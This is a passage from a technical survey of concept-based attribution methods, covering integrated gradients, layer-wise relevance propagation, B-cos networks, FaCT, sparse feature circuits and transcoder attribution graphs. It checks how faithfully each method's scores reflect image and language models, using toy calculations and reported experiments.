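| a × b | 6 | 0, 0 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| max(0, a + b − 4) | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4 |

In the last row, Shapley values and integrated gradients both sum to the output but divide it differently. Shapley values split it equally because the output is zero unless both concepts are present. Integrated gradients gives a larger share to the concept with the larger value because both concepts have the same slope along the path. Each method has its own convention for sharing an interaction, so a reader needs to know which one produced the scores.

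Integrated gradients also takes less computation, because it evaluates the head at only a few dozen points along the path instead of on every subset of the concepts.

### The curvature bound

Kůr and colleagues also bound the additivity error of insertion, occlusion and gradient-times-input for nonlinear heads. With c as the vector of an input's concept coefficients, the bound is

additivity error ≤ M × √(average of ‖c‖⁴).

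M limits how fast the decoded head's gradient can change. The gradients at two sets of coefficients a distance d apart differ by at most M × d. An affine head has a constant gradient, so M is 0 and the additivity error disappears.

The proof replaces the decoded head with a linear approximation. Over a distance of ‖c‖, the head can differ from this approximation by at most M‖c‖²/2. The individual scores can also differ from the approximation's contributions, and these differences add up to at most another M‖c‖²/2. The total error for one input is therefore at most M‖c‖², and taking the root mean square over inputs gives the bound.

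For the multiplying head, the gradient is (b, a). It changes exactly as much as the coefficients do, so M is 1. With values of 3 and 2, ‖c‖² is 9 + 4 = 13, so the bound is 13, while the actual additivity error is 6. Gradient-times-input scores are the line's contributions by definition, so the second half of the argument is unnecessary and the bound drops to 6.5.

The bound was far looser in the experiment with the nonlinear decoder, ranging from about 1,700 to 2,700, while the largest additivity error was about 4.5. The attribution error was 0.1–0.4% of the bound. Kůr and colleagues had to estimate M from sampled pairs of nearby points, and the resulting bound varied by up to 40% between random seeds.

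The test also uses a decoder that the theorem doesn't strictly cover. The decoder contains ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so no finite M exists if the data cross such a point, and an estimate of M will tend to grow as the sampled pairs get closer together. For the same reason, the theorem gives no general guarantee for the lower layers of ReLU networks such as ResNet-50.

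The measured errors are more informative than the bound. With 50 concepts at the penultimate layer, the additivity error was 0.09 for gradient-times-input, 2.40 for insertion and 4.46 for occlusion. Gradient-times-input scores add up exactly to the output of a function that scales in proportion when all its inputs are scaled up together. A ReLU network with small internal biases nearly does this, which may explain the low error. The −4 in the table's last head breaks the proportionality, so the gradient-times-input scores total 5 for an output of 1.

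Using more concepts did not reliably improve the scores. As the number of concepts grew, the fidelity error on the predicted class fell, but the additivity error of insertion and occlusion rose. For insertion, the attribution error stayed nearly constant.

### Small errors with misleading scores

None of the five error measures compares an individual concept's score with a correct value. The additivity and attribution errors depend only on the sum of the scores, so scores of 6 and 0 for the multiplying head would give the same errors as 3 and 3. The trained mapping in the previous section also had zero error on its data by all five measures, even though it gave A a score of 5 and A's contribution under the network's own weights was 6.

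Small errors do not make the concepts meaningful either. Any three independent directions, even random ones, reconstruct the toy activation perfectly. With a linear head, all five errors are then zero, even if nobody can say what the directions represent. Kůr and colleagues say that the meaning of concepts must be evaluated separately.

### Concept importance as attribution in concept space

The bounds show how well the scores add up, but a user may care more about whether the scores rank the concepts correctly. Fel and colleagues (2023) address this by treating concept coefficients as the inputs of the decoded head, so any method that scores pixels by their effect on a network can score concepts instead. Yeh and colleagues had already noted in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that TCAV corresponds to the ordinary gradient and ConceptSHAP to Shapley values, and had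 suggested extending other pixel-based methods to concepts.

Fel and colleagues derived seven new concept scores in this way. The table shows several of them, along with the gradient and Sobol indices, for the toy reconstruction (3, 2, 0).

| Measure | What it computes | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope along the concept | 2, 1 |
| SmoothGrad | The average slope over noisy copies of the coefficients | 2, 1 |
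| VarGrad | The variance of that slope | 0, 0 |
| Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, occlusion | The concept's contribution | 6, 2 |
| RISE | The average output when the concept is intact and random masks shrink the others | 7, 5 |
| Sobol index | The share of output variance that involves the concept | 0.9, 0.1 |

VarGrad cannot rank the concepts here because a linear head's slope is constant. The gradient and SmoothGrad do not account for how much of each concept is present. For the reconstruction (1, 3, 0), A contributes 2 and the second concept contributes 3, but both measures would rank A first.

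Fel and colleagues prove that four scores are optimal on three tests at the penultimate layer: gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE. Two of the tests, C-Deletion and C-Insertion, work like the removal and addition tests of CRAFT's scores. On these two, any score that ranks the concepts in order of their contributions is optimal. The reconstructed logit is the sum of the contributions plus the bias, so removing the largest contribution first always lowers it fastest. Sobol indices are therefore also optimal on these two tests when no contribution is negative, since squaring the contributions then preserves their order.

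The third test, C-μFidelity, removes random sets of a fixed number of concepts and correlates the drop in the logit with the sum of the removed concepts' scores. The correlation reaches its maximum of 1 if every score equals a × contribution + b, where a and b are the same for all concepts and a is positive.

Scores can be optimal under these tests without summing to the reconstructed logit or having the right sign. RISE gives A and B scores of 7 and 5, which sum to 12, although the reconstructed logit is 8. If B's contribution were −2 instead of 2, RISE would give A a score of 5 and B a score of 1. The ranking would still be correct, but B would have a positive score even though it lowers the logit.

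The published formula for integrated gradients needs a correction before it can be used to explain a logit. Its derivation ends with an extra factor of ½, which would give scores of 3 and 1 for the toy reconstruction. The correct scores are 6 and 2, since the slope of a linear head is constant along the path. The theorem still holds because halving every score changes neither the ranking nor the correlation.

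The theorem also assumes that the reconstruction equals the activation. All three tests run on the reconstruction, so a user still needs the fidelity error to detect when the residual has a large effect.

Fel and colleagues compared eight importance measures at four depths of a ResNet-50, averaging over ten ImageNet classes. They plot the results as curves and don't give numerical scores for each measure. On all three tests, the measures generally did better toward the end of the network. Fel and colleagues recommend using NMF at the penultimate layer with integrated gradients, which they compute from 30 points along the path.

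The optimality result holds only at the penultimate layer. At lower layers, interactions between concepts can make a score misleading even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose the rest of the network computes max(a, b) + c, with values of 5, 5 and 1, so the output is 6. Removing a or b alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the maximum at 5. Occlusion therefore gives scores of 0, 0 and 1 and ranks c first, even though a and b together account for 5 of the 6. Removing the concepts in the order c, a, b gives outputs of 5, 5 and 0. The order a, b, c gives 6, 1 and 0, so it lowers the output more on average.

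## Using the original parameters below the last layer

With a linear head, each entry of the activation has one weight per class, so a concept's contribution follows directly from the weights. At an earlier layer, several nonlinear layers separate the concept from the logit, and no single weight connects the two. A method can still use only the network's own weights by working backwards, dividing the logit among the units of the layer below, then each unit's share among its inputs, and so on down to the chosen layer. The weights determine how much each input adds to a unit, but not how to divide the unit's share when some inputs raise its value and others lower it.

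### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards in this way. Suppose unit i has activation aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to unit j in the next layer. It adds zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j, whose total input is zⱼ. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule gives unit i the share

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ,

and the relevance of unit i is the sum of its shares from all the units it feeds. The process starts with the logit as the relevance of the output. The fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ add up to 1 for each unit, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This property, called conservation, is the layer-by-layer form of attribution completeness.

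A single hidden unit is enough to show that conservation does not fully determine the scores. In this example, the unit computes ReLU(2x − y) and has an output weight of 3. At x = 3 and y = 1, its value is 5 and the output is 15. Of the unit's value, x contributes 6 and y contributes −1, so the basic rule assigns (6/5)·15 = 18 to x and (−1/5)·15 = −3 to y.

Another rule, z⁺, counts only positive contributions, so x receives the full 15 and y receives 0. Both rules belong to, or are closely related to, a family that multiplies the shares of the positive contributions by α and those of the negative ones by β. This family preserves the total whenever α − β = 1.

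| Rule | Relevance of x | Relevance of y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18 | −3 | 15 |
| Positive only (α = 1, β = 0) | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 30 | −15 | 15 |
| α = 5, β = 4 | 75 | −60 | 15 |

Every row uses the true weights and adds up to the output, so the choice of rule is a further assumption. Removing an input and measuring the change in output doesn't single out one rule either. Setting x to 0 lowers the output by 15, which matches the second row, but setting y to 0 raises it by 3, which matches the first.

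Conservation also requires counting the scores assigned to biases. For the head max(0, a + b − 4) from the previous section, the basic rule assigns −4 to the bias, so the input scores alone add up to more than the output.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) notes that the basic LRP rule gives the same result as gradient-times-input in networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. The rule is therefore also affected by the noisy gradients of deep networks. Practitioners often use different rules in different parts of a network to get more stable explanations, so the term "LRP" alone does not specify how a score was computed.

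### Concept Relevance Propagation

Most users of LRP keep only the pixel heatmap and discard the relevances of the hidden units. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) use those relevances as concept scores in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Their method, CRP, usually treats each channel of a convolutional layer as one concept. The channel's importance for an image is the sum of its relevance over all locations.

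CRP also shows which parts of the input a concept's relevance comes from. It carries out the usual backward pass, but at the chosen layer it sets the relevance of every other channel to zero:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · δⱼ · Rⱼ,

where δⱼ is 1 if unit j belongs to a selected channel and 0 otherwise. Selecting two channels in one layer adds their relevances together. Selecting channels in two different layers keeps only the relevance that passes through both.

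Adding a second hidden unit, ReLU(y), with an output weight of 2 shows the benefit of conditioning. At x = 3 and y = 1, the output is then 15 + 2 = 17. Ordinary LRP with the basic rule gives 18 to x and −1 to y. Conditioning on the first unit gives 18 to x and −3 to y, and conditioning on the second gives 0 to x and 2 to y. So y lowers the output through the first unit and raises it through the second, but ordinary LRP combines these effects into a single score of −1.

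People usually name a channel by looking at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead pick the images in which the channel has the most relevance for a class, because a channel can activate strongly without affecting the output. They found four channels in a VGG-16 network that all responded to buttons. For an image of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had mostly positive relevance, and a channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. In an activation map, the channels would have looked redundant.

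Another experiment tested relevance scores by changing the network. For an image of a safe, much of the relevance lay on a watermark, and the most relevant channels there responded to white strokes in written characters. The experimenters set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another and recorded the classifier's confidence. The channels supported the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe without them. One of these channels also had high relevance for watermarked images in other classes, including whistles, mops and can openers. But the network also used it for a puma's whiskers and for spiders' webs, so deleting it to stop the network relying on watermarks could harm legitimate predictions.

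In a user study, 25 people for each explanation method judged whether a black border around an image had influenced a classifier. A true positive is a correct "yes" and a true negative is a correct "no". Guessing would give a rate of 50% for both.

| Explanation | True positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients heatmap | 53.7% | 49.7% |

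Participants rated CRP as the least clear of the five methods tested, even though they did best with it. Those who saw integrated gradients did worst but were the most confident. The study shows that the whole CRP explanation helps people detect a known shortcut, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the relevance scores, because the heatmap groups saw no example images.

### Letting relevance choose the concepts

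A network may spread a concept over several channels. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) allow concepts to be subspaces, as MCD does, and use relevance to find these subspaces.

They insert a virtual layer that splits the activation a into its projections onto subspaces at right angles to one another, then adds the projections back together. The network's output does not change. If the columns of Uₖ are a basis for subspace k, its relevance is

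Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc),

where c, the context vector, has one entry for each unit: the unit's relevance divided by its activation. With a linear head and the basic rule, c is simply the class's weight vector. Rₖ is then the dot product of the concept's part of the activation with the weights, which is MCD's relevance for subspaces at right angles. Below the last layer, c plays the role of the class weights but changes from input to input.

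The context vector also depends on the propagation rule. In the single-unit example, the activation is (3, 1). The basic rule gives c = (18/3, −3/1) = (6, −3), and the positive-only rule gives c = (5, 0). The example has two concepts, along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| Rule | Relevance of (1, 1) | Relevance of (1, −1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Positive only | 10 | 5 | 15 |

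The change of rule reverses the ranking, although the network, the input and the concepts are all the same.

Chormai and colleagues propose two ways to choose the subspaces. One, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the subspace with the highest average relevance. For a single direction u of length 1, the relevance is (u·a)(u·c) = uᵀ(acᵀ)u. The direction that maximises the average relevance is the top eigenvector of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ. Replacing c with a would give PCA without centering. PCA keeps directions in which the activations are large, while PRCA also requires the output to respond to them.

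This search can find a direction whose relevance exceeds the output. With a = (3, 1) and c = (6, −3), the output is 15, but the best direction has a relevance of about 18.1 and the perpendicular direction has about −3.1. A high PRCA score therefore doesn't indicate that the rest of the activation is unimportant, because the search tends to leave evidence against the class in the remainder.

Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the whole activation space into several concepts. Its objective ignores negative relevance and rewards subspaces that are highly relevant in some images. It also rewards an even division among the subspaces, so two concepts with relevances of 5 and 5 score higher than two with 9 and 1. Similar scores across DRSA concepts may therefore reflect the objective rather than the network. The optimisation starts from random subspaces and is not guaranteed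 to find the best solution. For the basketball class in a VGG-16, four subspaces corresponded to the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball.

The experimenters tested the subspaces by removing 16-by-16-pixel patches from images in order of relevance, inpainting the gaps, and tracking the network's output. They found the subspaces from 10,000 activation vectors for each of 50 ImageNet classes and tested them on separate images. Lower scores in the table mean the output fell faster.

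| Subspaces, with LRP | VGG-16 | NFNet-F0 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 5.97 | 3.75 |
| One direction from PCA | 7.92 | 6.64 |
| One direction from PRCA | 5.36 | 3.84 |
| Four random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 |
| Four subspaces, DRSA objective without relevance | 3.20 | 1.96 |
| Four subspaces from DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 |

PRCA did much better than PCA in both networks. Relevance information also improved the four subspaces in VGG-16 but made no difference in NFNet-F0.

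Chormai and colleagues suggest that one PRCA direction can do better than the whole activation because it removes evidence against the class. This explanation would fit the arithmetic above, but the advantage appeared in only two of the six combinations of network and attribution method, and in one of those it was well within the error bars. The test also compares pixel heatmaps, so it supports the choice of subspaces but doesn't check the size of each concept's score.

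### The objection from Sixt, Granz and Landgraf

Sixt and colleagues argue that several propagation rules produce explanations that hardly depend on the network's later layers. Those layers decide between classes, so such an explanation could not account for the prediction.

Their argument concerns what happens when the positive-only rule passes through many layers. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix of shares with no negative entries. Suppose two units each divide their relevance between two units below. The first passes down 70% and 30%, and the second 40% and 60%. The layer below receives (0.7, 0.3) if all the relevance starts in the first unit, and (0.4, 0.6) if it all starts in the second. After another layer with the same shares, the two results are closer together, at (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48).

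The gap between the first entries shrinks from 0.3 to 0.09, and after five layers it is about 0.002. Both starting points approach the same split, roughly 57% to 43%. Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this result for sequences of non-negative matrices that converge, apart from some special cases. The product approaches a matrix of rank 1, whose output has the same pattern for every input and differs only in scale. Users normalise heatmaps, which removes the difference in scale.

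The basic rule avoids this problem because its shares can be negative. DeepLIFT, a related method, also avoids it. DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

They tested the prediction on 200 images per network, mostly with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In one test, they compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In another test, they propagated two random relevance vectors down from a late layer. With every method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, the cosine similarity between the results reached at least 0.99 in some part of their tests. The rule with α = 2 and β = 1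 converged despite its negative shares.

A common remedy is to use the basic rule in the dense layers at the top of the network and another rule in the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, this made the heatmaps respond to changes in the later layers, but it mainly rescaled whole areas of the image and left the details inside them unchanged. In ResNet-50, it did not solve the problem.

For concept scores, the strength of the objection depends on the concept's layer. Relevance reaches a late layer after only a few steps, so it has had less opportunity to converge. The button channels that Achtibat and colleagues examined had nearly opposite relevances for two classes, so those scores depended on the class. A score at an early layer is more doubtful if the layers above it use a positive-only rule. Relevance can also converge between the concept's layer and the pixels, so two concepts could have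 different and reasonable scores but nearly identical heatmaps of where they appear.

One reply questions the randomisation test that often accompanies this objection. The test randomises the weights from the last layer downwards and checks whether the heatmap changes. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises this test, and there are good reasons not to rank methods by it. Randomising the top layers leaves the activations below them unchanged, so any method that multiplies by those activations will keep part of its original pattern. A method that returned new random noise each time, however, would pass. But this reply answers only part of the objection, because the convergence proof and the test with two different classes do not require randomised weights.

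*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) replies differently, by reinterpreting the heatmaps. It accepts that they often barely change when the weights do, but notes that the methods have still helped to find spurious correlations. It concludes that the maps represent the input information used in a decision and are not scores of the inputs. If that is right, the affected rules can still help people see what a network detected, but their numbers should not be used to rank concepts.

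*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts modified propagation rules among several hidden choices that cause attribution methods to fail when papers don't state them. A report of relevance-based concept scores should therefore name the rule used at each layer. It also helps to compute the scores for a second, unrelated class. If the concepts rank almost the same for both classes, the scores are probably not very informative about the decision.

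### B-cos layers

Instead of choosing a rule for an existing network, one can build a network whose layers come with a decomposition. B-cos networks do this by replacing the usual combination of weights, bias and ReLU. A B-cos unit has a weight vector ŵ of length 1 and no bias, and its output for an input x is

(ŵ · x) · |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1),

where cos(ŵ, x) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and B is a fixed number. When B is greater than 1, the output shrinks if the input points away from the weights. Training therefore encourages weights that align with the inputs they respond to, which tends to make the resulting explanations easier to read.

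For any given input, the cosine factor is just a number. Multiplying ŵ by it gives a set of effective weights, and the unit's output is their dot product with x. A whole layer is then a matrix that depends on the input, and a stack of layers is the product of such matrices:

f(x) = W̃(x) x.

Each class's row of W̃(x) contains one effective weight per input entry, so multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the products gives exactly that class's logit.

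For example, if B = 2, ŵ = (0.8, 0.6) and x = (7, 24), the dot product is 5.6 + 14.4 = 20. Since x has length 25, the cosine is 20/25 = 0.8, and the output is 0.8 × 20 = 16. The effective weights are (0.64, 0.48), and the contributions are 4.48 and 11.52, which add up to 16.

This is not the only decomposition that sums exactly to the output. The effective weights treat the cosine as fixed, but it changes with the input. Gradient-times-input accounts for that change and gives about 7.7 and 8.3, which also add up to 16. Setting the first entry to zero lowers the output by 7.36, not 4.48. A bias-free ReLU network is also an input-dependent linear map, and gradient-times-input recovers its effective weights. The form of a B-cos network therefore provides a natural convention for decomposing the output, but a convention is still needed.

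### FaCT: concepts inside the forward pass

B-cos layers on their own explain a logit in terms of pixels or channels. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues add concepts by placing a sparse autoencoder between two of the layers. Their network, FaCT, passes only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the later layers, so the residual cannot affect the output.

The contribution formula follows in three steps. At one image location, the autoencoder turns the activation into coefficients u₁, …, u_K and rebuilds it as

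ă = u₁v₁ + … + u_Kv_K,

where the v's are the concept directions. The remaining B-cos layers act on the reconstruction as an input-dependent linear map. If w̃ is the map's row for the class at this location, the location adds w̃ · ă to the logit. Substituting the sum for ă gives

w̃ · ă = u₁(w̃ · v₁) + … + u_K(w̃ · v_K).

The contribution of concept k is uₖ(w̃ · vₖ), summed over all locations, and the contributions of all concepts sum to the logit. ICE uses the same formula at the last layer, with the fixed class weights in place of w̃. FaCT's version works at any layer because w̃ summarises all the layers above it. The additivity error is zero, and the fidelity error is also zero because the network itself uses the reconstruction.

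The autoencoder's encoder also has no biases, so a concept's coefficient is an exact sum of contributions from pixels or from concepts at an earlier layer. In an image of a school bus, an early concept for the color yellow accounted for 4.3% of the logit.

All classes share the same concepts, so two logits can be compared concept by concept. For a basketball image that the network misclassified as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both classes. Subtracting one class's contributions from the other's would show which concepts made the volleyball logit higher, as it does with a linear head.

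Parchami-Araghi and colleagues started with B-cos networks already trained on ImageNet, kept their weights fixed, and trained autoencoders with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts. In most cases, no more than 32 concepts could be active at a location. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points compared with the same networks without autoencoders. This figure excludes any accuracy lost by switching from a conventional network to a B-cos network. Computation increased only slightly, with a DenseNet-121 taking 108 to 112 seconds to process 50,000 images, up from 104 seconds.

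An exact formula does not guarantee that people can understand the concepts. In one study, 38 participants found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the channels of the B-cos network, which suggests that single channels are often poor concepts. Some of FaCT's concepts still received low ratings. Autoencoders trained with different sparsity settings learned somewhat different concepts, so the list of contributions depends partly on the training run.

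### The deletion test

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared FaCT's contributions with two other importance measures, saliency (the gradient along a concept) and Sobol indices. They used 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with eight images each. All three measures ranked the same concepts in the same network, so differences in how methods find concepts could not affect the result. They removed concepts in order of importance and recorded the logit of the predicted class and the overall accuracy. Both fell faster when FaCT's contributions determined the order, and the difference was larger at earlier layers.

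At the early layers, much of the initial drop came from a few concepts that were active in every image. The researchers think these concepts represent an average activation that the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. Removing them damages the network whatever the image shows. When they repeated the test but always kept these concepts, the sudden drop disappeared, and FaCT's contributions still did better than the other two measures.

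The result is good evidence that the contributions identify concepts the network depends on, though the competing measures were relatively weak. Saliency doesn't account for a concept's amount, and Sobol indices leave out its sign. Sobol indices also take a lot of computation to estimate for thousands of concepts, so the experimenters used only 4 sampling designs, compared with 32 in CRAFT. Even this required more than 32,000 forward passes per image. A stronger comparison would include gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, which account for both amount and sign. Without them, the test cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the B-cos decomposition itself.

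FaCT's scores describe the altered network, with its B-cos layers and autoencoder. If that network is deployed, they describe the model in use. FaCT would be a surrogate, however, if used to explain a conventional ResNet-50 already in service. Its exact sums would not measure how closely it matches the original, and a small difference in accuracy would not be enough to show a match.

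## The same choice in language models

A language model takes text as input and returns a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector, called the residual stream, for each token in the text and add to it at every layer. In each layer, attention adds information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then adds a nonlinear function of the token's own vector.

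In language models, the concepts are usually directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, called features. The head is everything after the chosen activation. It can include many layers of attention and MLPs, and no single set of weights links a feature to a logit through all of them. Researchers can still score features inside the original network, or replace some of its parts with others that are easier to trace.

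### Features plus an error term

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep the original network. Their autoencoders write an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + … + f_Kv_K + b + ε,

where the v's are the features' directions, the f's are their amounts, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. ICE and CRAFT would pass only the reconstruction to the head. Marks and colleagues add ε back, so the later layers receive the original activation and the output stays the same. The fidelity error is therefore zero, however poor the autoencoder is. FaCT also has no fidelity error, but only because its developers built a network that runs without ε.

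The features and the error each get a score, based on a pair of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The quantity to explain is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on the first input, replaces one feature's amount with its value from the second, and records how much this quantity changes. That requires a separate run for each feature. Attribution patching instead estimates all the changes from one gradient:

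effect of feature i ≈ (change in fᵢ) · (gradient · vᵢ), and effect of the error ≈ gradient · (change in ε).

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Marks and colleagues found that it underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations, as integrated gradients does. Their published formula sums the ten gradients but omits the division by ten, which a reimplementation should include.

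The toy classifier shows how the attribution splits among A, B and the error. Suppose the activation is (3, 2, 1) for the first input and (1, 2, 4) for the second, so the logit falls from 7 to 0. A contributes 2·(1 − 3) = −4, B contributes 0, and the error contributes −1·(4 − 1) = −3. These effects add up to the full change of −7 because this head is linear. In a deep network, the estimates need not add up to the real change.

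The error accounts for 43% (3/7) of the effect but only 7% (1/14) of the first activation's squared length. A good reconstruction can therefore leave a large part of the effect unexplained. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained, errors made up 1–15% of the activations' variance. Removing the residual stream errors still severely disrupted the model, while removing those at the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

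A large error share means that the named features leave out much of what drove the output, though the features' own scores can still be correct. The error also bundles many directions into one node, so its score doesn't show whether it covers one missing concept or hundreds. Marks and colleagues noticed that errors accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the autoencoders were better, and they suggest using this share to measure an autoencoder's quality. The calculation should sum absolute values, because error scores of +3 and −3 at two layers would otherwise cancel.

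### Sparse feature circuits

A sparse feature circuit consists of the features and errors whose estimated effects exceed a threshold, along with the strongest connections between them. To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues set every other node to its average value and compute

[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m is the quantity to explain, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. They call this score faithfulness, but it measures how much of the behavior the circuit preserves, not whether the explanation describes the right mechanism.

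The experiments used Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, on tasks that require matching a verb to its subject. Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the performance, while preserving half took about 1,500 neurons. The comparison is biased toward the features because some of the nodes are errors, each of which contains far more information than a neuron.

People also have to read the circuit, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the circuits the researchers interpreted were smaller than the ones that scored well. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like…", they interpreted a circuit of 86 nodes with a score of 0.21, which means it preserves only about a fifth of the behavior by this measure.

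The scores can still be useful for changing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then inspected the circuit and removed the features that seemed irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while accuracy for gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The removed features therefore included many that the classifier used, although this test doesn't show whether the size of each score is accurate.

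### Replacing MLPs with transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained in 2024 that MLPs make it hard to trace one feature's effect on another because a feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They therefore used transcoders, sparse replacements for the MLP that bypass its nonlinearities. The direct connection between features in two layers then becomes a fixed number, the dot product of the vector the earlier feature adds to the residual stream and the vector that determines when the later feature activates.

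Studies disagree about how transcoders compare with sparse autoencoders. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders equal or better on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, but the Gemma Scope team found them strictly worse at six layers of Gemma 2 2B. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoders with a skip connection, which lets some of the input bypass the features, offer a better trade-off between interpretability and lost performance.

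Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs based on a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature takes its input from one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + … + Wℓ→ℓ aℓ,

where aⱼ contains the feature activations at layer j and Wⱼ→ℓ turns them into contributions to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error over all layers plus a penalty on active features. The researchers trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

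### An exact copy for one prompt

In a full replacement model, CLT reconstructions take the place of all the MLP outputs. Each reconstruction error changes the input to later layers, so the errors can compound. Ameisen and colleagues use a different version, the local replacement model, to explain a single prompt. They build it in these steps:

- They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs, and the numbers by which its normalisation layers divide each activation.
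- They freeze the attention patterns and these normalisation denominators at the recorded values, so neither can respond to later changes.
- They replace each MLP with the CLT's features.
- At each layer and token, they subtract the reconstruction from the recorded MLP output and add the difference back as a constant, called an error node.

If y is the recorded MLP output and ŷ is the CLT's reconstruction, adding the error makes the layer return ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y, so all later activations and logits match the original. They would match even if the CLT always returned zero, because the error nodes would then supply the whole output. The match is therefore not evidence that the CLT approximates the MLPs well. It also holds only for the chosen prompt, because the error nodes contain that prompt's errors.

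After these steps, the only nonlinearities left are those that decide whether each feature is active. Everything between one feature's activation and the next feature's input is linear, so each connection, or edge, has an exact value:

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

The weight includes every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention. Each feature's incoming edges from tokens, earlier features and error nodes add up to its input before the activation threshold. If two features contribute 6 and 2 and an error node contributes −1, the input is 7. An error node has no incoming edges, so a researcher cannot trace an effect back any further than that node.

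An edge is only a hypothesis about the original network, because the CLT may respond to a change differently than the network does. Suppose an MLP returns max(0, x − 2), and a transcoder approximates it as ½x. When x is 3, the MLP returns 1 and the transcoder returns 1.5, so the error node is −0.5 and the sum is exactly 1. If an experimenter lowers x to 2, the local replacement returns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 but the MLP returns 0, so the graph predicts only half of the real drop.

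Freezing attention also means that the graph doesn't show why attention selected a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raises the logit for "Sally", but not that attention selected this token because it came after "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer.

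The method runs quickly on fairly large models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes its use on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Computing a graph limited to the 7,500 most influential features took seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the largest.

### How often replacements agree with the original

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that without error nodes, the replacement and the original agree on the most likely token about 50% of the time. That figure comes from Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for the 18-layer model. They used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the original's easiest predictions and its mistakes.

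Agreement can be much higher on a narrow set of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for Qwen-3 0.6B with transcoders, on prompts from the study's own tasks. The models, transcoders and prompts all differ from those behind the 50% figure, so the two results are compatible. Agreement is best measured on the kind of text that the explanation is about.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested a replacement that keeps only about 50 of an MLP's own neurons for each token, choosing the most active. Without correction, this replacement matched the original model poorly. After they trained a linear map to correct its output, it matched the original model's next-token probabilities more closely than the transcoders did, although it still reconstructed the MLP's output considerably less accurately. This is consistent with the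 error bounds, which limit only the worst case. Part of the neurons' advantage may come from the map, because it was trained directly to match the original model's probabilities.

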